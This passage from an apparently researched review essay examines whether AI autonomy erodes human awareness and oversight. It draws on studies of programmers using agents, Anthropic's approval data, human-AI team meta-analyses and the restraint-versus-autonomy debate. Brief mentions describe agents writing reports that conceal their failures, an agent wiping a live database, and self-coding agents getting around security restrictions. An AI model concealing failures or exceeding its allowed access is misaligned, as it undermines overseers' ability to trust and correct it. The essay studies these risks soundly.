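| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
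| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, close to the average of those who worked without AI. This suggests the damage came from handing the thinking to AI rather than from having AI available. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with, and might have done better than average without it.

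The experiment supports Bainbridge's fear about later generations. It is not evidence of deskilling, because the participants had no skill with Trio to lose. It also lasted only about an hour, whereas people at work might learn a library over weeks of use. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than chatbots, because people using an agent can get code without thinking through a series of questions.

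### Do programmers understand code that an agent wrote?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files directly and showed each change for them to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot restricted to general code examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

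The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, of which they could now see only short extracts. Next, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button. Everybody used the restricted chatbot for this, so the students who had worked with the agent had to take over from it.

People who used the agent built a more complete page in less time but understood it less well, with a large difference in their answers (d above 0.8). Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted changes automatically tended to understand less. These results support the awareness link, at least if understanding your own code counts as situation awareness.

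Agent users did worse at recalling which elements their code contained and at explaining what a piece of code was for, but not clearly worse at predicting how the page would behave if somebody changed the code. Of the question types, prediction is the closest to Endsley's third level of awareness, projecting what will happen next. Forgetting a function's name may matter little at work, where a programmer can open the file.

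The evidence for the takeover link was weaker. Agent users did slightly better than the others at adding features, because they started with a more complete page. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first pages were equally complete, the agent users did worse. The researchers interpret this as a sign that poor understanding made the code harder to extend. But a chatbot user who built a complete page was probably an unusually good programmer. The analysis adjusted for scores on a short background quiz, though the quiz may not capture all of the difference in skill.

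In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) let participants see the code so that they didn't have to rely on memory. The 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot, without knowing that a test would follow. The researchers then inserted errors into the code for the participants to find.

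On average, people found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task showed significantly worse understanding. Finding a fault in existing code is much closer to a real takeover than answering a quiz is. The average gap was fairly modest, but each task involved only one short method. In a large system, a programmer would also need to know how the many methods fit together.

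Smaller studies give mixed results. Oertel and colleagues describe a 21-person study by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in understanding between people with and without AI. In another study, with 15 participants, GitHub's Copilot assistant improved performance but not understanding of the existing code. Participants who frequently checked its work understood more. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined ten experienced developers using Copilot. One couldn't explain a solution that passed 112 of 136 tests, while another gave a good explanation of one that passed only 31.

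People can therefore produce successful work without understanding it, and AI probably makes this more common. There is weaker evidence that programmers cope badly as a result. Balepur's agent used GPT-4.1 and Shen and Tamkin's chatbot used GPT-4o, both far less capable than the agents of late 2026. A newer agent can write much more code before anyone looks at it, so its user may know less about the code, but the user also has fewer reasons to take over. A programmer who needs to understand the code can ask an agent to explain it, which most of these tests did not allow.

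### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Outside experiments, people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

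People also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, though the longest ran for more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking each step in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. That makes sense, because people can click "approve" without reading what they are approving. In the office game, people ignored most of the low-autonomy agent's questions. A programmer who skips routine approvals and then examines the result may know more about the agent's work than one who clicks through every approval.

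But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. A beginner who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Suppose that over 100 turns a beginner refuses six actions and interrupts five times, while an experienced user on automatic approval interrupts nine times. The experienced user interrupts more often but makes fewer corrections in total, nine compared with the beginner's 11.

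People also interrupt for reasons that require little awareness. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who dislike working with an agent may give up before 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

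Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent improved and needed less help. These figures don't show whether staff still noticed the agent's remaining mistakes.

The data only record what people did, so they can't show whether users became less aware of what the agent was doing. Anthropic could learn more by interrupting a sample of willing users to ask what the agent had just changed, or by planting errors for them to catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If people on automatic approval caught as many errors as those who approved each step, approving fewer steps would simply be a better use of their time.

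Experienced users seem to want something between the two. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 people to help design a system for adjusting agents' autonomy. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. These are opinions from a small group, but nearly all had at least eight years of programming experience.

### Office work

Simkute and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, asked why people sometimes become less productive when they use AI to produce text or code. Drawing on older automation research and studies of generative AI users, they gave four reasons: people move from producing work to evaluating it, the tool reorganises their work in unhelpful ways, its suggestions interrupt them, and it makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

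The move from producing to evaluating closely resembles Endsley and Kiris's shift from active to passive processing. But Simkute and colleagues were mainly explaining lost productivity while the AI is working properly. They therefore challenge the benefit that the lumberjack effect predicts when automation works, as well as warning about the harm it predicts when automation fails.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 office and professional workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Participants also said they spent more of their effort checking and combining the AI's output.

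These are self-reports, and someone who has stopped thinking critically may not realise it. People's ratings of their own situation awareness have the same weakness. Workers may also trust AI most with simple tasks that need little thought, in which case trust would not be the cause of the reduced critical thinking. The survey did not test whether people who reported less critical thinking let more mistakes through.

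Experiments on learning avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which about a thousand school students practised mathematics. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores, without AI, by 17%. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates learned more about an unfamiliar topic when they could use AI. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without AI, and the gain lasted at least a week.

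The two tasks may explain the difference. A student who copies the answer to a maths problem misses the practice, but one who asks AI about an unfamiliar topic may get a clear explanation. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also learned more when they asked for explanations than when they only asked for code.

### More time than a pilot, and more to read

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2024) extends four concerns from aviation to AI: poor vigilance, difficult takeovers, deskilling and automation bias. Sellen and Horvitz describe this as extrapolation. The takeover problem seems the least likely to transfer unchanged, because in most programming and office work the situation doesn't get worse while someone stops to think.

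The pilots of flight 447 had less than five minutes to understand a stall. Programmers usually have time to rebuild their awareness, because they can stop an agent, run the code, compare it with the previous version and restore that version. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service appeared irreversible, but its own AI classified the actions, often with little knowledge of what happened next.

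Even rare irreversible actions can do serious harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an agent wiped a company's live database. Stopping the agent afterwards would not have restored the data. A company can reduce this risk by keeping backups and requiring a person's approval for the few actions that nobody can undo. This would also give people fewer requests to read.

For most other work, the limit is how much a person can read. Suppose a programmer can carefully review 300 lines of code an hour and an agent writes 3,000 lines in a morning. A full review would take ten hours, so the programmer has to choose what to check. Tests help with this choice, but they catch only the kinds of fault that a person or the agent thought to test for. In the *Hedwig* survey, the most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 of the 21 respondents mentioned.

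A missed bug may also be discovered months later. By then the programmer may have forgotten the code, or may never have understood it. The programmer still has more time to investigate than a pilot in a cockpit, but also has much more to learn before fixing the bug. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their code better when the agent had written it more simply, so agents that write less and simpler code could make later bugs easier to fix.

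Programming may be one of the easier kinds of office work to supervise. Anthropic points out that people can test software by running it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A lawyer can pause an agent that is analysing a contract and discard its report, but has no similar test to show whether the agent missed a clause.

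## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases involve very different work. The supervisor of a test car might have two seconds to step in, while a programmer might have a week. Some people could check what the machine had done and undo it, and others could do neither.

| Case | People | Did the machine advise or act? | Time to step in | Can people check or undo its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
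| Laboratory experiments | Mostly students new to the task | Both | Seconds to minutes | Often possible to check, with nothing real at stake |
| Nuclear control rooms | Licensed crews | Acted at the higher degrees of automation | Minutes | Crews can check readings and contain some faults |
| Airline cockpits | Professional pilots | Mostly acted | Seconds to minutes | Pilots can check instruments but can't stop the aircraft |
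| Supervised cars and driverless taxis | Drivers, test operators and remote assistants | Acted | Seconds in a moving car, longer if a taxi can stop | Drivers can watch the road, but nobody can undo a crash |
| Medical imaging and colonoscopy | Experienced doctors and trainees | Mostly advised | Doctors rarely had to take over mid-task | A second reader can check, but a missed cancer may stay hidden for months |
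| Office game with an AI teammate | Volunteers new to the game | Asked, suggested or acted | Seconds, with little at stake | Wrong labels were obvious and easy to replace |
| Programming and office work | Students, programmers and office workers | Agents acted, chatbots advised | Usually as long as needed | People can test and restore code, but a few actions are irreversible |

Researchers also tested different failures and measured different outcomes. The last three columns below give the evidence on whether more autonomy lowers awareness, whether lower awareness worsens takeovers, and whether the loss matters enough to change the design.

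| Case | What failed | What researchers measured | Awareness link | Takeover link | Design link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | The machine stopped, missed something or gave wrong advice | Routine and takeover performance, awareness, workload | Weak support | Some support | Untested |
| Nuclear control rooms | A plant valve, which halted the procedure | Response to the fault, ratings of which readings mattered | Conflicting results | Untested | Untested |
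| Airline cockpits | Sensors, instruments and autopilot settings | Accidents, simulator errors, pilots' thoughts | Mixed | Some support | Untested |
| Supervised cars and driverless taxis | Software misjudged a pedestrian, or a simulated car handed back control | Takeover times, side tasks, crashes | Depends on what drivers do instead | Some support | Some support, but for removing the driver |
| Medical imaging and colonoscopy | The AI was wrong, missed a cancer or was off | Detection rates, accuracy after wrong advice | Slight support | Untested | Contradicted for one screening system |
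| Office game with an AI teammate | The robot brought wrong labels | Scores, replies to messages, opinions | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Programming and office work | Researchers inserted errors or restricted the AI | Understanding of code, finding errors, adding features | Supported | Weak support | Untested |

No case supports all three links. The best evidence on design comes from breast screening and driverless taxis, but neither the Swedish trial nor Waymo's crash figures measured anyone's awareness. The experiments on programmers tested understanding, but they give little idea of whether its loss would justify a different design.

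The most consistent finding is that people often accept a machine's mistakes when the mistakes are not obvious. Students accepted wrong diagnoses from a life-support aid, and radiologists followed wrong ratings of mammograms. But most players in the office game worked around the robot's wrong labels, which were easy to spot.

### Differences in the work

The cases differ in how much time people have to take over. Flight 447's crew had less than five minutes, an attentive operator in the Tempe test car would have had a few seconds, and a programmer can have a week. These differences are too large to come from the choice of research method. Time affects the takeover link, because people who can look around first may recover their awareness before they act. It also affects the design link, because a slow takeover does less harm when the situation isn't getting worse.

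But these differences are between tasks, and one field can contain both kinds of task. A programmer can restore yesterday's code but not a live database that has no backup. Doctors reading mammograms rarely have to take over from AI, but surgeons might. Wickens and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. If it failed partway through, the surgeon would immediately have to manage without it.

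How easily people can check the machine's work also varies with the task. A programmer can test an agent's code by running it, but a radiologist can't test a suggested rating that way. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents sometimes write reports that conceal their failures, so reading an agent's summary isn't enough to check its work.

It is harder to say how much expertise matters, because the experts and the novices did different tasks. The best comparison comes from mammography, where very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as less experienced colleagues. That result concerns automation bias, and none of the seven cases compares loss of awareness between more and less experienced people, so experts could lose as much awareness as students do.

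### Differences in measurement

Differences in how researchers studied awareness may help explain why the results conflict. Jamieson and Skraaning reported that nuclear crews' awareness rose with automation. Tao (2021), however, found that a high level of automation in a nuclear plant's emergency procedures reduced operators' awareness, although they performed well and had a lower workload.

Both experiments concerned nuclear procedures, so a difference in field can't explain why their results disagree. The type of procedure might explain it, since the crews in the first experiment were testing a relief system rather than dealing with an emergency. The way awareness was measured might also explain it, because Jamieson and Skraaning's questionnaire covered which readings had been important, not what the readings were. In other cases, researchers treated mind-wandering, eye movements or answers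 about code as signs of awareness. These signs don't necessarily change together. Moens and colleagues identified 38 tools for measuring awareness, but found only limited evidence on how well most of them work.

The laboratory, nuclear simulator and office game studies varied how much the machine did, but most of the medical studies only compared having AI with not having it, so they can't show whether a more autonomous AI would be worse. The two comparisons can give different results. In the life-support experiment, having any aid made students much more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, but a more extensive aid made no significant difference.

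The failures also differed in difficulty. The nuclear crews faced a stuck valve several times, and the robot in the office game never stopped working, but the radiologists had no warning that some of the suggestions would be wrong. A field could seem to escape the ironies only because researchers there tested an easier failure.

Aviation may look worse than it is because Gawron's list leaves out most of the flights that automation made safer, whereas the Swedish screening trial and Waymo's crash rates include both good and bad outcomes.

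In medicine, the evidence for benefits is also stronger than the evidence for harm. Sánchez concludes that randomised trials have shown AI helping doctors detect disease, while the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. The harm may be modest, or researchers may not yet have run the large trials needed to find it.

Results can vary widely even within one trial. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided detection among six experienced Norwegian doctors after they had used AI, but one doctor's rate fell by 7.6 percentage points and another's rose by 13.4. Much of this variation is probably chance, since the second doctor did only 47 colonoscopies in the final phase. Still, when individual doctors vary this much, the difference between the Polish and Norwegian averages is weak evidence that the two groups really differ.

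These problems make it impossible to conclude that people maintain awareness better in a control room than in a laboratory. A much safer conclusion is that the same loss of awareness would do more harm in a cockpit than in most offices.

### How well awareness predicts performance

Few of the seven cases tested the takeover link directly, so the best general evidence comes from pooling studies across fields. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) found an average correlation of only 0.26 between awareness and performance. None of the ten measures of awareness they looked at had an average correlation much above the conventional "medium" size, so choosing a better measure from among them would not make the link strong.

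Suppose that more autonomy lowers awareness by half a standard deviation. If the correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance is entirely causal, performance would fall by 0.13 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.26). Most of the experiments in the seven cases were far too small to detect a change of that size.

The same reasoning applies to Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment, in which students with the more automated system took 0.46 standard deviations longer to resolve missed conflicts. If awareness correlates with performance at 0.26, it would have to fall by almost 1.8 standard deviations (0.46 ÷ 0.26), a very large drop, to explain the whole delay. Either awareness matters more during takeovers than for performance in general, or something else caused much of the delay.

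Awareness may well matter more in some tasks than in others. Bakdash and colleagues thought its correlation with performance could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Losing half a standard deviation of awareness would lower performance by 0.30 standard deviations at the top of that range and slightly improve it at the bottom. Their analysis left most of this variation unexplained, so it doesn't show which tasks depend most on awareness. Random errors in measuring awareness may also hide part of the link, because they push correlations towards zero.

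Bakdash and colleagues warn that improving people's awareness may not meaningfully improve their performance, and suggest that major theories of awareness may need revision. A designer who adds a display to help people take over should therefore test whether they can do so, because higher awareness scores alone would not show that people could cope with a failure.

### Are people and AI better together?

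Keeping a person involved is worthwhile only if it improves the outcome or protects against failures. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether it improves the outcome, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

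| Experiments | Difference from the better of the two alone, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose between fixed options, such as calling a hotel review genuine or fake. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it came from only 34 results, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decision tasks was statistically significant.

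The relative ability of the two partners made an even bigger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Together they managed 69%, less than the AI alone. People scored 81% when classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%.

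The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. That would explain the bird result, where people seem to have used the AI's correct answers without accepting too many of its mistakes. It also fits the trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone.

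The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score a little higher by luck, and the combination has to beat that higher score. This could explain some of the loss where the two were close, but probably not a gap as large as the one in the last row of the table.

Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore carried out a new meta-analysis of generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

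The pattern was much the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 results included the AI working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20, which was still statistically significant. The AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two were more evenly matched on creation tasks.

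Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance, too few to be informative. The newer result is more promising, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

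Both meta-analyses matter for the design link because they show that adding a person doesn't automatically improve the result. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, simply giving a person the final decision may lower average performance more often. But the averages don't measure how well people cope when the AI stops working, or any loss of skill over the following months or years. A person who slightly worsens most decisions could still be worth keeping if they prevent a rare disaster.

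### Why one effect can justify opposite designs

Weighing common gains against rare losses requires a calculation. Suppose that a more autonomous design gains *g* on each routine case and costs an extra *L* on each failure, with both measured in the same unit, such as minutes of work. If a share *p* of cases fail under either design, more autonomy pays when

(1 − p)g > pL

Rearranging this gives the break-even failure rate. More autonomy pays as long as

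p < g ÷ (g + L)

Now suppose that more autonomy makes people 12 seconds slower to respond to a failure in two workplaces. In an office, the delay might waste a little time. In an air traffic control room, it might let two aircraft get dangerously close. The effect on people is identical, but *L* is much larger in the control room. The numbers below are only an illustration, with *g* set at 1 in both workplaces:

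| | Office (L = 5) | Control room (L = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even failure rate | About 17% | About 0.5% |
| Average effect of more autonomy if 2% of cases fail | +0.88 | −3.02 |
| Cases in a row without a failure needed to be 95% confident that the rate is below break-even | 17 | About 600 |

If 2% of cases fail, the office should choose more autonomy and the control room should choose less. Neither could make that choice from an experiment that measured only the 12-second delay. The control room would also need far more testing before it could trust the more autonomous design, because a failure rate of 0.5% is hard to distinguish from one of 2% in a small trial.

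The calculation treats *L* as fixed, but Endsley's automation conundrum implies that it may grow as failures become rarer and people pay less attention. Suppose that *L* is 50 and engineers halve the failure rate. The more autonomous design then becomes less worthwhile only if *L* rises above 101, slightly more than double. A more reliable machine could therefore leave people much worse at handling each failure and still be better on average. The seven cases don't estimate how quickly *L* grows, so they can't show how often greater reliability would make results worse.

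## Less autonomy, more autonomy, or a different design question

Many researchers conclude from the ironies that designers should limit what AI does by itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more a machine does by itself, the less its supervisor knows about the situation.
2. AI will still fail in situations that its designers did not foresee.
3. People must catch those failures.
4. Designers should therefore limit the AI's autonomy, so that people know enough to catch them.

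The conclusion also depends on assumptions that the list leaves out. Lower awareness has to make people noticeably worse at catching failures, but awareness and failure detection are only weakly related on average. Restraint also has to prevent enough harm to outweigh the routine performance it gives up, and the break-even calculation compares the two. But most critics of restraint instead deny one of the first three claims or object to measuring autonomy on a single scale.

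A hospital AI that handles medication orders shows how the positions differ in practice. When a doctor orders a drug, the AI checks the dose against the patient's weight, allergies, test results and other drugs. Depending on the design, it might warn a pharmacist, suggest another dose, or change the order and send it out. Suppose a nurse weighs a five-year-old at 44 pounds but types in 44 kilograms. The child weighs 20 kilograms, so an AI that sets doses by weight will order more than twice the right amount, even though its arithmetic is correct. The researchers discussed here did not write about this case, so the advice below is inferred from their general positions.

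### The case for restraint

Endsley's version of the argument, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, is that people need "meaningful control". They should know enough about the situation to oversee the AI and be able to correct it in time. She suggests dividing the work so that people keep roles that use their expertise. An AI that hands a task back should give people time to rebuild their awareness of the situation. Developers should test people and AI together under realistic conditions, and again after every significant change to the AI. She also discourages the words "intelligent" and "autonomous", because they lead people to expect too much.

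Besides advising less automation, Endsley wants better displays and AI that can detect its own limits. But she doesn't think displays are enough, because people who rely on a machine may be looking elsewhere when they have to step in. Onnasch's team similarly recommended that people keep some part in choosing actions.

In the hospital, pharmacists might work out children's doses themselves and then compare them with the AI's. Someone who has to calculate a dose is more likely to wonder why a five-year-old weighs 44 kilograms than someone who only has to press "confirm". But this takes up time the AI was supposed to save. Endsley could reply that pharmacists need to do it only for enough of the risky orders to stay attentive and in practice.

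Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, put more weight on authority. They advocate "human-controlled autonomy", in which people make the final decisions however capable the system becomes, even when the operator is remote. They want people to be able to take over quickly, and they want the system to keep records that show whether it or the operator was responsible for a mistake. They criticise the SAE driving levels for assuming that nobody needs to monitor a car at Level 4 or 5.

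Final authority does little good if people don't know when to use it. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe could override it at any moment. Xu and colleagues partly address this by adopting a demanding definition of control from van Diggelen and others. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to know that their actions are lawful. Developers must also have tested the system and trained the operators to use it. A hospital that only gave pharmacists an override button would not meet this standard. A log of every decision would help investigators trace the child's overdose to the wrong weight, but it wouldn't prevent the overdose unless somebody noticed the error in time.

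Xu and colleagues also say that researchers still need to test whether the lumberjack effect holds for AI systems with different degrees of autonomy. The argument for restraint starts from a claim close to this one, so their recommendation goes beyond the evidence.

Others state the principle more firmly. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) holds that humans should "retain ultimate decision rights", particularly where safety or ethics is at stake. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes the AI's authority depend on risk. In some work, AI may propose decisions under mandatory supervision, but in high-risk operations such as controlling a surgical robot, it should only support the people who decide. A hospital following this approach might let the AI propose changes to ordinary orders, but only let it provide information when an order involves a drug that can kill at the wrong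 dose.

An older FAA design standard gives two reasons for keeping the user in command: the user is responsible for the task, and automation can fail. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the user is responsible only if the law or the employer makes them responsible.

### A ban on fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want an outright limit. They distinguish five kinds of system by how much of a program the AI model controls:

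| Kind of system | What the AI model decides | What it might do in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarise an order |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Send an order to the urgent or the ordinary queue |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Look up a weight and run a dose calculator |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Investigate an odd order, revise it and message the ward |
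| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Write a program that changes how the pharmacy handles such orders |

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy. They judged that more autonomous agents could be more efficient and more helpful, but that risks to safety, security and privacy would also grow. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and preferred "semi-autonomous" systems, over which people keep some control.

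This classification is based on reasoning rather than a measurement of harm, but some of the reasons are good. One is that mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has only about a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps correctly (0.99^50). Another is that an agent that writes its own code may find a way around security restrictions, such as a block on contacting outsiders. Developers can enforce these restrictions in the first four kinds of system because they control what code the agent can use.

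Exactly what they want to ban is less clear. Their introduction defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels puts any system that creates and runs new code at the highest level. Under the table's broader definition, the ban would cover coding agents that programmers already use every day. Under the introduction's narrower definition, an agent could run its own code inside a restricted environment, and the dispute would then be about how well the restrictions work.

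The most serious objection comes from two of the same researchers, Mitchell and Ghosh, who argued with Samir Passi in 2026 that overseeing agents wears down people's attention and skills. If they are right, semi-autonomous agents depend on oversight that people will do badly.

The 2025 argument can still hold despite this, because some limits don't depend on anybody's attention. Unlike a pharmacist's approval of each order, software that blocks doses above the maximum for a patient's age can stop the child's overdose even if nobody has noticed the wrong weight. But it protects patients only against mistakes that somebody anticipated, and the argument for restraint is mainly about mistakes that nobody foresaw.

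For those, Mitchell and colleagues point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping people involved, but it also shows that they need something to compare the machine's answer with. A pharmacist who can see only the weight the AI used is much less able to catch an error than one who can also see last month's weight.

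### Making failures rare enough

People who favour more autonomy can accept that supervisors lose awareness and still think the gain in reliability is worth it. Some simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that an AI makes a harmful mistake in a share *e* of orders, and pharmacists catch a share *c* of those mistakes. The share of orders in which a mistake reaches a patient is

e(1 − c)

Now engineers make mistakes *k* times rarer. In the worst version of Endsley's automation conundrum, the pharmacists stop paying attention and catch nothing, so the share is *e*/*k*. The new system is still safer if

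k > 1 ÷ (1 − c)

Pharmacists who catch 60% of the AI's mistakes therefore protect patients as much as a 2.5-fold cut in its error rate would, and those who catch 90% protect them as much as a tenfold cut. If an AI makes ten harmful mistakes in 10,000 orders and pharmacists catch six, four reach patients. With a better AI that makes only one, at most one reaches patients even if nobody checks the orders.

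This treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a pharmacist's slip usually affects one patient, while a faulty software update could change doses on every ward in the same night. The hospital also has to know how reliable the AI is. To be 95% confident that it makes a harmful mistake in fewer than one order in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 orders in a row without one, and someone would have to check those orders carefully enough to catch any harmful mistake.

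A defender of autonomy could answer that hospitals handle many orders, so they can collect this evidence faster than an airline can collect evidence about crashes, and that they can try each update on one ward first. On this view, hospitals should hand over particular kinds of order, such as repeat prescriptions for adults, once the AI makes fewer harmful mistakes on them than pharmacists do. Children's orders would need their own test, because children's doses depend more on weight and good results with adults would be weak evidence about them.

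### Freedom for a capable teammate

Another argument for autonomy is that AI can't be a good teammate if it has to wait for permission. Endsley cites McNeese and colleagues (2018) among researchers interested in developing AI that can work in a team with people. As she describes it, this AI would track how its human partner is doing, align with that person's goals, and offer information or help without being asked. It would be most useful when the person was busy and least able to approve anything. In the office game, for example, the adaptive robot answered the door when its partner hadn't noticed the bell.

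Suppose a blood test at three in the morning shows that a patient's kidneys are failing. An AI with this freedom could hold the next dose of a drug that the kidneys normally clear, and message the doctor on call. An AI without it would only send the message, and the nurse might give the drug before the doctor replied.

An AI that can act alone may still be unable to cooperate, though. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues suggest that few things are more troublesome to a group than a colleague who does tasks perfectly well alone but can't coordinate with anyone. If the AI withholds a dose and the ward doesn't know why, a nurse may assume it is a fault and get the drug elsewhere.

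Supporters of AI teammates can agree, since they want the AI to communicate as well as act. They could also limit its freedom to actions that people can reverse. A nurse can give a held dose an hour later but can't take back one that the patient has swallowed. This rule wouldn't suit every drug, because delaying antibiotics by an hour can endanger a patient with sepsis. The AI's freedom would have to vary with the drug and the patient, which requires the kind of judgment that people doubted it had.

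### Designing without a human safeguard

One could also argue that people shouldn't be the ones who catch the failures. In security operations centres, analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. An organisation therefore can't count on somebody reading every alert. The paper proposes that AI take on more of this work under varying amounts of human supervision, but it doesn't propose removing the analysts.

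In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association, sets out what a developer would have to do instead. HFES would allow AI to run safety-critical operations without an operator if a certification process showed that the AI was at least as safe as "experienced, unimpaired humans". This is a stricter standard than Waymo's, which compares its driverless taxis with the average human driver. Any AI that could do harm would also have to return to a safe state when it failed.

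HFES does not favour more autonomy in general. If a system relies on an operator, HFES wants developers to demonstrate that operators can notice problems and take over in time, even when distracted. It would also make developers liable for how their systems perform, because users often can't know when the AI has reached its limits. That removes one of the FAA's reasons for keeping the user in command.

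The safe state would be difficult to define in a hospital. A taxi can usually stop, but a hospital that stopped all medication would soon harm its patients. HFES could reply that the safe state can vary by order. The system might continue the last dose a doctor approved, hold the drug, or send the order to a pharmacist. Sending orders to pharmacists works only if the hospital still employs enough of them who can do the job without AI, so deskilling is again a problem.

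For the child with the wrong weight, this approach would make the developer responsible for building in a check. Nobody would expect a pharmacist to notice that 44 kilograms was too heavy for a five-year-old, so the AI would have to compare the weight with the child's age and earlier records, and calculate no dose until someone had weighed the child again.

### Better feedback instead of less automation

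The first claim in the argument for restraint has critics too. In his 1990 paper, Donald Norman blamed inappropriate feedback for many automation problems. He used the example of a China Airlines jumbo jet that slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated for the imbalance without alerting the crew, until it no longer could and the aircraft rolled into a dive. Wickens lists the same event under complacency because the crew failed to monitor the engine. Norman pointed out that a human copilot who kept having to correct the aircraft in one direction would probably have mentioned it.

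He argued that making automation either less or more intelligent could help. In his view, the automation of the time was intelligent enough to take over in normal conditions, but not to handle every abnormal one or to keep up a commentary as a colleague would.

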